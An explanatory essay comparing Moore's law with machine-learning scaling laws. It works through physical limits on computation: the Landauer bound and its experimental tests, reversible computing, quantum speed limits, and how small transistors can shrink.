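# Physical Limits in Hardware and Scaling in Machine Learning: When a Limit Can Be Deduced and When It Is Assumed

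## Moore's law, scaling in machine learning, and the comparison between them

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In machine learning, a program acquires its abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes, and nearly everything that people now call AI depends on it. Chips and machine learning have both improved for long stretches at a fairly steady percentage rate, and forecasters often use the history of chips to predict the future of AI. Some conclude that AI is close to a limit because transistors are close to the size of atoms. Others expect AI developers to get past the limits that experts predict, as chipmakers often have.

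### Transistors and Moore's law

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. In the type used in modern chips, current runs along a silicon channel between two contacts. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a metal electrode above it, called the gate. The voltage on the gate determines whether current can flow, and the on and off states represent binary 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together can perform one step of logic, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Perkowitz, in *The physics of novel computation*, describes digital computing as the work of billions of these switches etched onto silicon. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon containing many transistors and the wiring between them. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has fitted almost 100 billion transistors onto a chip the size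 of a fingernail.

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in terms of cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He argued that putting more components on one chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. But the share of chips that work falls as they grow more complex, and beyond some point each component gets more expensive again. The cheapest design had about 50 components in 1965, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, so he projected 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. The Computer History Museum counts only five data points behind that projection.

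Growth had kept to Moore's predicted line when, in 1975, he analysed where it had come from. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) recounts that analysis. Part of the growth came from larger chips and part from finer features. He attributed the rest, about half, to "circuit and device cleverness", much of which involved removing unused space. The most complex product on his chart, a type of memory, already had its active areas side by side, leaving no more space to remove. He therefore expected that contribution to disappear, and lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. He allowed five years for the change, but growth slowed at once. In a 1997 interview with Gibbs, *Gordon E. Moore*, he denied ever having given the figure of 18 months that people often attribute to him.

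The name came from Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. It is misleading because the trend, unlike a law of nature, depended on companies spending heavily to sustain it. Moore told Gibbs that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He estimated research spending for that year at about $2.5 billion for Intel and $20 to $30 billion for the whole industry. He described the trend to Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, as "an observation and a projection". Even Intel's own rather bullish account, *Moore's Law*, describes it as "not a scientific law". According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), it describes the best rate at which the industry could extract economic value from improvements in manufacturing. Friedman and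 Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, prefer to call it a regularity.

Moore's law is a regularity that can slow or stop without breaking any law of physics. It has slowed, though the date depends on which quantity is measured. The cost of a transistor levelled off around 2012, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The number of transistors per unit of area has grown markedly more slowly since 2020, according to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) finds that growth in the number of transistors per processor has also slowed, based on counts through 2025. Computing power has kept rising, but more through specialised designs, better software and larger numbers of chips than through smaller transistors. People use "Moore's law" loosely for all of these trends, and sometimes for the idea that technology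 in general accelerates, but strictly the term covers only the number of transistors on a chip.

### Training, loss and compute

A machine-learning model is essentially a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The loss measures how far its predictions were from the text that followed, so a lower loss is better. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text.

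Most of this work consists of multiplying and adding. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total for a training run is its compute. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, breaks it into four factors:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

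Utilisation is the share of time that the chips spend calculating. It stays well below 100 per cent because they also wait for data from memory and from each other. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would, at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or compute grows. In Constantin's summary of the law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Each further tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by the same proportion, so a thousandfold increase lowers it by about 30 per cent in all. Some versions of the formula include a floor below which the loss cannot fall.

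A given drop in loss does not translate directly into ability at a task, and Constantin finds it difficult to say what 11 per cent amounts to in practice. Neural scaling laws also don't include time. They relate loss to a resource that somebody has to supply, whereas Moore's law relates the number of transistors to the date. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but also cite cases where the simple ones break down.

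Researchers can also improve algorithmic efficiency by finding training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The usual example is AlexNet, which set a new standard for recognising objects in photographs in 2012. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about three a year, and they cite an estimate of a factor of about six a year for modern models.

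Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those at the reference date therefore counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly rates. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They stress that all three rates are uncertain, though the hardware rate is perhaps the least uncertain.

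### Two arguments from the same history

The pessimistic comparison between chips and AI, set out in full, runs as follows:

1. Progress in chips has met, or is meeting, a limit fixed by physics.
2. Machine learning resembles progress in chips in the relevant way.
3. So machine learning has a limit too, and forecasters can foresee it.

The first step is supported by the fact that matter consists of atoms, so there must be a smallest possible transistor. Moore told Courtland in 2015 that the industry was already "very close to the atomic limitation". The second step is a linking premise, an assumption that ties the quantity that is limited (transistor size) to the quantity being forecast (AI capability). It is incomplete until someone specifies the relevant way in which Moore's law and scaling in machine learning are alike. One candidate is that both are exponential improvements in a single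 technology. Soft Machines holds that all such improvements eventually level off because they reach physical or economic limits. Another candidate is the likeness between the two "laws". In Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think*, for example, the scaling laws of machine learning add "a second exponential" to the story that Moore's law began.

The optimistic comparison starts from the same industry:

1. Experts repeatedly predicted limits on chips, and the predictions failed.
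2. Predictions of a limit on AI resemble those predictions in the relevant way.
3. So predictions of a limit on AI will fail as well.

Moore can be cited for this side too. In the same interview, he told Courtland that he could never see more than a couple of generations of chips ahead before some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding". Twenty years earlier, he had written that he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock. Friedman and Hanbicki can also be cited for both sides. They write that engineers have defied warnings of the end of Moore's law for more than two decades, but that the atomic limit remains.

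A pessimist and an optimist about scaling in machine learning could therefore agree on every fact about chips. The pessimist reasons from the limit on chips itself, and needs a further premise that the two technologies are alike in the relevant way. The optimist reasons from the track record of people who announced such a limit, so the premise needed there is that forecasts of a limit in machine learning are like the earlier ones about chips.

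### Analogue and input

Both arguments use chips as an analogue of machine learning, a separate case similar enough to learn from. But chips are also an input to machine learning, because models train on them. Writers often don't distinguish these two relations. The Arena essay, for example, describes how better hardware allowed researchers to build larger models, and in the next paragraph compares scaling laws with Moore's law.

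Constantin treats chips as an input to machine learning, because they affect how much compute a training run can use. If transistors stop shrinking, and no other improvement in chips makes up for it, the peak speed of a chip stops rising as it used to. A training run of a given length on a given number of chips then performs fewer operations than it would have under the old trend, and the loss falls by less. This argument does not require machine learning to resemble chipmaking, and it would hold just as well if progress in AI had been irregular while Moore's law ran smoothly.

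The effect of a limit on one input depends on the other inputs. At the yearly rates Genewein and colleagues use, a complete halt in hardware improvement would reduce the growth of effective compute from about 11-fold to 7.5-fold a year, if investment and algorithmic progress continued at the same rates. That is a big assumption, because buyers might spend less on chips that had stopped improving, or more to make up the difference.

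The analogy does not depend on this arithmetic. It would be just as strong if researchers trained their models on machines whose speed had never changed, and the history of aircraft or printing could replace the history of chips if the resemblance was there. The analogy also leads to a different forecast. A limit on chips, as an input to AI, would make compute scarcer or more expensive than people expected, whether or not the analogy holds. A limit inferred by analogy would apply to machine learning itself, to how much models can learn or how efficiently they can learn it, and would remain even if compute were free.

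### Kinds of limit

"Limit" has several meanings in these debates, and they differ in what it would take to overturn the claim.

| Kind of limit | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bound | Laws of nature, together with a stated description of the device or process | Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy (the Landauer bound), about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature |
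| Proved bound | Mathematics, from a stated definition of the task and of the allowed operations | Finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons |
| Conjectured bound | Mathematics, plus a statement that experts believe but have not proved | If P ≠ NP, no fast method always finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities |
| Trend-based limit | A curve fitted to past data and then extended | A floor on loss, estimated from the way a fitted curve flattens |
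| Engineering limit | Present designs, materials or costs | Cold air cannot remove the heat from a 120-kilowatt rack of AI chips, so operators use liquid |

In the first example, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. In the third, P ≠ NP means that for some problems, a proposed solution is quick to check but no quick method exists for finding a solution.

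A correct bound can still be of little use to a forecaster if it is loose, meaning that real systems remain far from it. The Landauer bound is loose for present chips, which use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more energy per operation, according to Soft Machines. The gap is far wider for computing speed, at roughly 35 orders of magnitude according to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). A bound on one kind of device can be closer to present performance. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers only CMOS, the transistor technology of today's processors, and estimates that its energy efficiency could still improve 50- to 1000-fold. That estimate would not apply to a computer built on some other principle, whereas the Landauer bound applies to any machine that erases bits.

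## What it takes to deduce a limit from physics

The Landauer bound applies even to machines that nobody has invented yet. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it, wrote in *Information is Physical* (1991) that thermodynamics began as a study of the limits of steam engines "in a way that would anticipate all further inventions". Such a limit doesn't depend on the state of engineering, so a forecaster can in principle use it decades ahead.

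The laws of nature do not refer to steam engines or computers, however. An argument that runs from a law to a forecast about a technology needs three parts:

1. A law of nature. For the Landauer bound, this is the second law of thermodynamics.
2. A description of the device or process. Here it is a memory that a machine resets while in contact with surroundings at a given temperature.
3. A linking premise. The Landauer bound limits the energy per erased bit. To turn it into a limit on the energy per operation, a forecaster has to assume that every operation erases a bit.

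Even when the physical law is certain, the description of the device or the step from the limit to the forecast can be wrong. Engineers can pass the limit without breaking the law by building a device that the description leaves out, as chipmakers did when they printed features finer than the diffraction limit seemed to allow. The forecast can also be wrong even though the limit holds exactly, if the quantity being forecast depends on something else.

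### From the second law to the Landauer bound

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts fit what an observer knows about the system. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law, the total entropy of a closed system never decreases.

*Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) models a bit as a particle in one of two valleys with a hill between them. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle in the right valley, whichever valley it started in.

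An operator who knows where the particle is can do this with no net use of energy. If the particle is already on the right, the operator does nothing. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it over the hill and recovers all the energy of the push by slowing it on the way down. But these are two different routines, and a computer normally applies the same routine whatever the data.

Landauer showed that no single routine can work without friction. The laws of motion for a frictionless particle hold equally well in reverse. Played backwards, the routine would take a particle at rest in the right valley and deliver it sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Those laws allow only one outcome from a given start, so the routine is impossible unless the particle gives up some energy as heat. The minimum amount follows in four steps:

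1. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1. For every arrangement of atoms that represents 0, there is a matching arrangement that represents 1.
2. After the erasure, only the arrangements for 1 remain. W has halved, so the entropy of the bit has fallen by k ln 2.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of kT ln 2.

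At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the result is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The same reasoning covers any operation that merges different inputs into one output. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. If the inputs are random and the machine keeps only the output, it loses about 1.19 bits, so the gate must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Landauer pointed out that his argument did not show that any device could reach this minimum.

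In the 1950s, John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of energy. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), reports that this proved false. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, writes of the whole search for such limits that "all of the first answers have been misleading", and explains how this mistake arose. A signal needs an energy of roughly kT to stand out from thermal noise, and people assumed that the machine must then lose that energy. The second law does not require this loss, because a circuit can recover the energy.

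Critics have also attacked the corrected version. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) replies to several of them. Shenker argued that a deterministic computer is only ever in one state at a time, so it never merges two states and doesn't have to dissipate any energy. Bennett answers that the energy requirement comes from the routine, not the particular data. A routine that could have merged two states has to remove the barrier between them at some point. The particle then spreads into twice the volume without doing any work, like gas leaking into an empty container, and the machine has to do work to compress it again.

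Earman and Norton objected that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law. Bennett largely agrees, and considers the principle a straightforward consequence or restatement of that law, but still useful for explanation. The objection doesn't weaken the bound as a limit on technology, because it implies that anyone who erased a bit while dissipating less energy than the bound, under the conditions Landauer described, would also have broken the second law.

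Those conditions need careful wording because moving an already random bit out of a computer and into its surroundings does not necessarily increase total entropy, as Frank (2019) points out in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*. Total entropy must increase when a machine discards a bit that is correlated with its other contents, such as the result of a calculation whose inputs are still in memory, because nobody can recover that correlation once the bit has dispersed into the random motion of atoms.

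### Testing the bound with a glass bead

Landauer's principle went untested for about fifty years because the heat from erasing one bit is so small. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues tested it in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They built Landauer's two-valley memory from a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second held the bead in place and created two valleys just under a micrometre apart.

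To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser over one second, which lowered the hill between the valleys from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the chosen valley with steadily increasing force, and raised the hill again. A fast camera tracked the bead, and the team used its path and the force on it to calculate the heat released, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

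Fast erasure released more heat than the minimum. As the team lengthened the cycle, the average heat fell and levelled off at the Landauer bound, with the excess roughly inversely proportional to the cycle's duration. In single runs the heat was sometimes below the bound, and occasionally negative, because random collisions with water molecules did part of the work. The bound is statistical, like the second law, so it applies to the average heat, which never fell below it.

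Erasure succeeded in about 95 per cent of cycles at best, and unreliable erasure is cheaper. For a success rate r, the minimum becomes

kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)].

At r = 0.9 this is 53 per cent of the full bound, and at r = 0.5, when the final state is random, it is zero. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) therefore classes the bead experiment as a test of partial erasure. Its own experiment used a trap that measures a particle's position and applies the force that a valley of the chosen shape would exert, which gives much finer control over the valleys.

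*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of this research, describes another experiment, which used two unequal valleys and found that erasing a bit can take less work than kT ln 2. Landauer's derivation assumed that 0 and 1 have the same number of arrangements, and he explicitly set the unequal case aside. The result doesn't violate the second law, but it shows that the kT ln 2 limit applies to a symmetrical memory.

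Frank finds the experimental confirmations unsurprising because the principle follows from statistical physics that is more than a century old. That seems logically right to me, but the experiments also settled whether a real device could get close to the minimum.

### Computing without erasing

Eric Lutz, one of the team behind the bead experiment, told Ball (2012) that nobody can go below Landauer's limit and that "Engineers will soon have to face that". His team put the energy per logic operation in silicon chips at about 1,000 times the limit, and cited forecasts that chips would reach it within a couple of decades. The experiment supports the claim that nobody can go below the limit, but the prediction about engineers also assumes that computers will go on erasing bits as they calculate.

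Landauer had considered in 1961 whether a computer could avoid erasure. He described a gate with three inputs, p, q and r, that leaves p and q unchanged and flips r only if both of them are 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as p AND q. The gate loses no information, because anyone who has the three outputs can work out the three inputs. But a long program built from such gates fills its memory with intermediate results, and each gate needs a fresh 0. Preparing those zeros is itself erasure, so Landauer concluded that a fully reversible machine would not be useful.

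Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. A general-purpose computer can be reversible at every step if it works in three stages:

1. It runs the program forwards and keeps a record of every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. Copying onto a blank is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank.
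3. It runs the program backwards, which uses up the record step by step and returns the memory to its starting state.

The machine ends with the input and the answer, and has erased nothing. Bennett first explained the idea to Landauer in 1971, and Landauer needed months to accept it. In 1994 Landauer admitted that he had assumed, "quite incorrectly", that the designer of such a machine would have to anticipate every possible computation. The second law and the Landauer bound still held, but the bound no longer set a minimum energy for computing.

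The heat a reversible computer releases per step approaches zero only as the machine slows towards a standstill, so using less energy means computing more slowly. Reversible computers also have to deal with errors. In one idealised design, frictionless billiard balls compute by colliding with each other. Bennett calculated that even with perfect balls and a perfect table, the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. A machine can correct its errors, but removing them means erasing information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Lloyd therefore expects any real computer to release some heat, even though computation in principle needs to release none.

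In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) works out how fast a computer can run once heat and errors are taken into account. Heat can leave a computer only through its surface, so the speed of a large conventional machine grows with the square of its radius. The speed of a reversible machine can grow with the radius to the power 2.5. A tenfold increase in radius would make the conventional machine 100 times as fast and the reversible one about 316 times as fast. Both increases are smaller than the factor of 1,000 that would result if speed grew with volume.

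Hardware has made slower progress than theory. Landauer (1994) mentions a superconducting design from 1982 and proposals from 1992 for reversible circuits in CMOS, the ordinary transistor technology. A normal CMOS circuit turns its stored electrical energy into heat each time it switches, whereas the proposed circuits return it to the power supply. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had run below the Landauer threshold but apparently could not scale. He also doubts that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips, which lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. In 2020, Earley still described reversible computing as largely neglected outside quantum computing.

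### The quantum limit on speed

Quantum mechanics ties speed to energy. Norman Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to reach a state that is perfectly distinguishable from the one it started in. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind. If every operation requires one, a computer can perform at most

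2E/πħ operations per second.

For one joule, that comes to about 6 × 10^33 operations per second. A machine that passes through a long series of different states, instead of flipping between two, can reach at most half that rate. Margolus and Levitin therefore conclude that an extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

Lloyd applied the limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He counted all the energy in its mass, E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum speed of 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated a memory of about 2 × 10^31 bits from the highest entropy that this much energy can have in a litre.

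To reach these figures, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors at full speed would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, and because they use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit. Describing the same kilogram as ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, lowers the limit by ten orders of magnitude, to Lloyd's estimate of about 10^40 operations per second.

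Even the lower figure is far above what today's computers achieve. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that all the world's computers, phones and servers together perform 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second. The bound for a single kilogram is at least 5 × 10^28 times as high.

A bound this loose can hardly help a forecaster choose between predictions, because it is compatible with both rapid growth and complete stagnation over the next two decades. According to Markov, Lloyd's result would allow Moore's law to continue for about 150 years, and a similar calculation by another physicist would allow 600. The chip industry's own roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons. At one doubling every two years, an error of a factor of a million in Lloyd's figure would change the date by only 40 years.

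Its linking premise is also open to challenge. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, accepts the theorem but denies that every operation needs a new, perfectly distinguishable state. He built a mathematical model of a quantum computer whose state is spread over many successive steps of a calculation at once. As the calculation advances, each new state overlaps heavily with the one before, so the computer can complete any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Its speed relative to its energy grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, without limit.

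Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation. A valid limit needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information in space and a maximum speed for signals. His model is theoretical, not a plan for a machine, but one counterexample is enough to show that the theorem about states does not by itself limit operations.

### Trying every 256-bit key

A loose bound can still be decisive when a task is large enough. Suppose that an attacker wants to read a message encrypted with a 256-bit key, a string of 256 zeros and ones, and plans to try every possible key. There are 2^256 of them, or about 1.16 × 10^77. If the attacker's machine erases just one bit for each key, the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin gives a minimum energy of

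1.16 × 10^77 × 2.87 × 10^-21 ≈ 3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use all of the Sun's present output for about 3 × 10^22 years, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Better engineering would not make the search feasible, and cooling the machine to 3 kelvin would reduce the energy only a hundredfold.

The attacker could try to avoid erasure. Counting is reversible because each number determines the one before it, and Bennett's method would make the test of each key reversible too. The energy calculation would then no longer apply, but at one operation per key, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would still need about 7 × 10^18 years to do the search. That figure depends on its own premises, including the one that Jordan disputes.

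Both calculations give a minimum for the resources needed to try every key. Concluding that the message is safe also requires assuming that an attacker has no better method. If somebody found a weakness that reduced the work to 2^128 steps, the Landauer minimum would drop to about 10^18 joules, which the Sun emits in three billionths of a second. Whether such a weakness exists depends on the mathematics of the cipher, not on physics.

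### How general a limit is, and how tight

Most limits that engineers meet are much less general than Landauer's or Lloyd's. In the 1980s the electrical engineer James Meindl sorted the limits on chips into five levels, each subject to the limits of all the levels below it. His *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond* treats only the lowest level as immutable.

| Level | Example from Meindl | What could move the limit |
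|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Thermal noise sets a minimum switching energy of several kT | Only a different description of the process, or a lower temperature |
| Material | Electric charge can cross silicon only so fast | Another semiconductor |
| Device | If the channel is too short, current passes even when the transistor is off | Another design of transistor |
| Circuit | Leakage stops a logic gate from working reliably below some size | Another type of gate, or smaller safety margins |
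| System | Delays in the wires bring the clock signal to different parts of a chip at different times | Another layout or architecture |

Limits further down the table depend on more detailed descriptions of the device, so engineers have more ways to build devices that don't fit the description. Even the fundamental example depends on a description, because it limits heat only in circuits that throw away the energy of each signal, which reversible circuits are meant to avoid.

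At every level, Meindl also separated theoretical limits, which come from the science of solids, from practical ones, which come from manufacturing. He added a third category, "analogical" limits, based on the history of other technologies. He suggested that silicon might follow the path of iron and steel, which stayed dominant for more than a century while aluminium, titanium and plastics took over special uses. He offered this as a guide to long-term expectations, but it rests on a similarity between two industries, and the physics in the other categories doesn't support it.

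Markov adopted Meindl's levels and asked how closely real systems can approach each limit. He found that engineers can often get around the limits on present technology, while limits on energy and power derived from first principles are very loose. Reasonably tight limits are rare. His main example, from a 1988 paper by Fisher, concerns parallel computing, in which many processors share a task.

A limit on parallel speedup follows from the law that no signal travels faster than light and a description of the computer as a grid of processors that each take up some space. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip there are about t² of these, and each can perform at most t steps, so together they contribute at most about t³ steps to the answer. A task that takes one processor T steps therefore takes the grid at least about the cube root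 of T steps, however many processors it has. In three dimensions, the minimum is about the fourth root. Leaving constant factors aside, a task of 10^12 steps needs at least 10^4 steps on a flat chip and 10^3 in a solid block.

This limit is useful because it already affects chip design. Markov reports that wires account for most of the volume and delay of modern chips, and that a signal can no longer cross a chip within one clock cycle. The limit can also be used to estimate roughly how much stacking circuits in three dimensions could help. Markov considers the potential gain significant but not dramatic.

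### A test for claimed limits

Anyone who meets a claim that a technology is approaching a physical limit can put five questions to it:

1. Which law of nature would a device have to break to pass the limit? If there is none, the claim concerns present engineering or an extended trend.
2. What does the argument assume about the device, including its materials, temperature and method of working? Could somebody build one for which this is false?
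3. What exactly is limited, and what is being forecast? If they differ, what evidence ties them together?
4. How far are present systems from the limit, and how long would they take to reach it at the current rate of improvement?
5. If there is a way around the limit, what does it cost in speed, energy, money or reliability?

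## How far transistors can shrink

Transistors cannot shrink forever, because each one needs at least a few atoms, and neighbouring atoms in silicon are about 0.24 nanometres apart (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Few forecasts about computing follow so directly from physics, but a forecaster also needs to know at what size the shrinking will stop and which other trends will stop with it.

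### Leaky barriers and missing atoms

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier in its channel keeps electrons from flowing from the source contact to the drain contact. The gate voltage raises or lowers this barrier.

Heat carries some electrons over any barrier, but the chance falls as exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. For a transistor's off current to be 100,000 times smaller than its on current, the barrier has to be about 11 kT high, according to nanoHUB's *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*. That is about 16 times the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2.

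The same exponential determines how sharply a gate can turn a transistor on. Even if the barrier follows the gate voltage exactly, a tenfold change in current takes

(kT/q) ln 10 ≈ 0.0259 volts × 2.303 ≈ 60 millivolts

at room temperature, where q is the charge of an electron. The size of the transistor does not appear in this formula, so the voltage cannot keep falling as transistors shrink. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts for the supply voltage, but at that level a transistor would pass at most about four times as much current when on as when off. They also cite a practical estimate of 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Present chips run at roughly 0.7 volts.

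The 60-millivolt figure is a physical limit for transistors in which electrons climb over a barrier. Engineers have built experimental transistors in which electrons pass through the barrier instead, and these can switch more sharply. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a 15-year forecast for the chip industry, describes such "steep" devices as the only remaining way to cut power in the long term. But most of them perform worse than ordinary transistors at normal voltages.

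Passing through a barrier without the energy to climb it is called tunnelling, and in an ordinary transistor it is a source of leakage. For a rectangular barrier of width a and height E, the chance that an electron of mass m gets through is roughly

exp(−2a√(2mE)/ħ).

With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, or about 11.6 kT, an electron's chance of tunnelling through is one in 1.5 trillion if the barrier is 5 nm wide. At 2 nm it is one in 75,000, so tunnelling lets through about as many electrons as heat does. At 1 nm it is one in 270. Electrons can also tunnel into the channel through the insulating layer under the gate, which was only several atoms thick by the time Markov wrote in 2014.

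A short channel also weakens the gate's control. The drain is so close to the source that its voltage lowers the barrier, and the transistor leaks current even when the gate is off. Chipmakers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In older transistors, the gate lay on top of a flat channel. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and in the newest "gate-all-around" designs, the gate completely surrounds thin sheets of silicon. Thinner silicon also improves control, but Semiconductor Digest describes an Intel experiment on transistors with gates 6 nm long in which thinning the silicon below about 4 nm added very little.

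At these sizes, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves, so no two are quite alike. Victor Moroz of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, says in a report by Lammers that the width of a fin varies by about 0.6 nm (one standard deviation), slightly more than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal. Fins narrower than about 3.5 nm may collapse during manufacture, so to allow for this variation, designers cannot safely aim for less than about 5.5 nm. The sheets in gate-all-around transistors vary by less than 0.2 nm, because manufacturers grow them in layers instead of etching them.

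IEEE's engineers expected channel length to stop shrinking at around 12 nm, because the gate would control a shorter channel too weakly. They expected the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, to stop at 38 nm, which leaves 12 nm for the channel, about 14 nm for the metal contact and 12 nm for everything between them. These are engineering limits, since Intel has made working transistors with 6 nm gates, but chipmakers have little reason to produce shorter transistors that leak more and have poorer contacts.

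### The smallest switch

A limit that doesn't depend on contacts or fins needs a simpler description of the device. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, considered any switch that stores a bit as the position of one electron, in one of two wells with a barrier between them. This is close to Landauer's model of a memory, but they used it to find a minimum size as well as a minimum energy. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, gives the same derivation with numbers for room temperature:

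1. If the electron has an even chance of crossing the barrier by itself, its position no longer represents anything. Setting exp(−E/kT) to one half gives a minimum barrier of E = kT ln 2, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.
2. An electron with this energy has a momentum of √(2mE). By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the switch must then be at least about ħ/√(2m kT ln 2) wide. For a free electron this is 1.05 × 10^-34 ÷ 7.2 × 10^-26 metres, or about 1.5 nm.
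3. Squares of that width fit into a flat layer at a density of about 4.7 × 10^13 per square centimetre.
4. The uncertainty principle also gives a minimum switching time of ħ/E, about 0.04 picoseconds (trillionths of a second).
5. If every switch operates at that speed and turns its energy into heat, the layer releases about 3.7 million watts per square centimetre.

Switches of the minimum size would be packed about 4,800 times as densely as the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a current processor for training AI models. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, according to Ho and colleagues.

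Heat is the more immediate problem, because the layer would give off about 600 times as much per square centimetre as the surface of the Sun. Zhirnov and colleagues cite an estimate that flowing liquid can remove at most about 1,000 watts per square centimetre from silicon, and they consider several hundred achievable in practice. At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, only one switch in 3,700 could run at full speed.

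Alternatively, all the switches could run 3,700 times more slowly, at about 7 billion operations per second. That would still be faster than today's processors, but a switch with a barrier of kT ln 2 fails half the time. Raising the barrier to 11 kT for reliability would cut the speed to less than half a billion operations per second, before counting the heat from the wires. Cooling the chip below room temperature does not help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the switches save.

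Heat therefore rules out combining maximum density with maximum speed, but it would still allow maximum density alone, since most of the switches could be idle at any moment, as they are in a memory. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that designers would have to give up speed to gain density, and that even entirely new kinds of electronic switch might not scale much further than silicon.

### What the 1.5 nanometres depends on

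Step 2 gives the size of a switch with the lowest possible barrier, and a higher barrier allows a smaller switch. Raising the barrier tenfold reduces the minimum width to about 0.5 nm. At full density and speed, however, it would also produce a thousand times the heat. Heat grows with the cube of the barrier height because the switches are closer together, use more energy each and operate faster.

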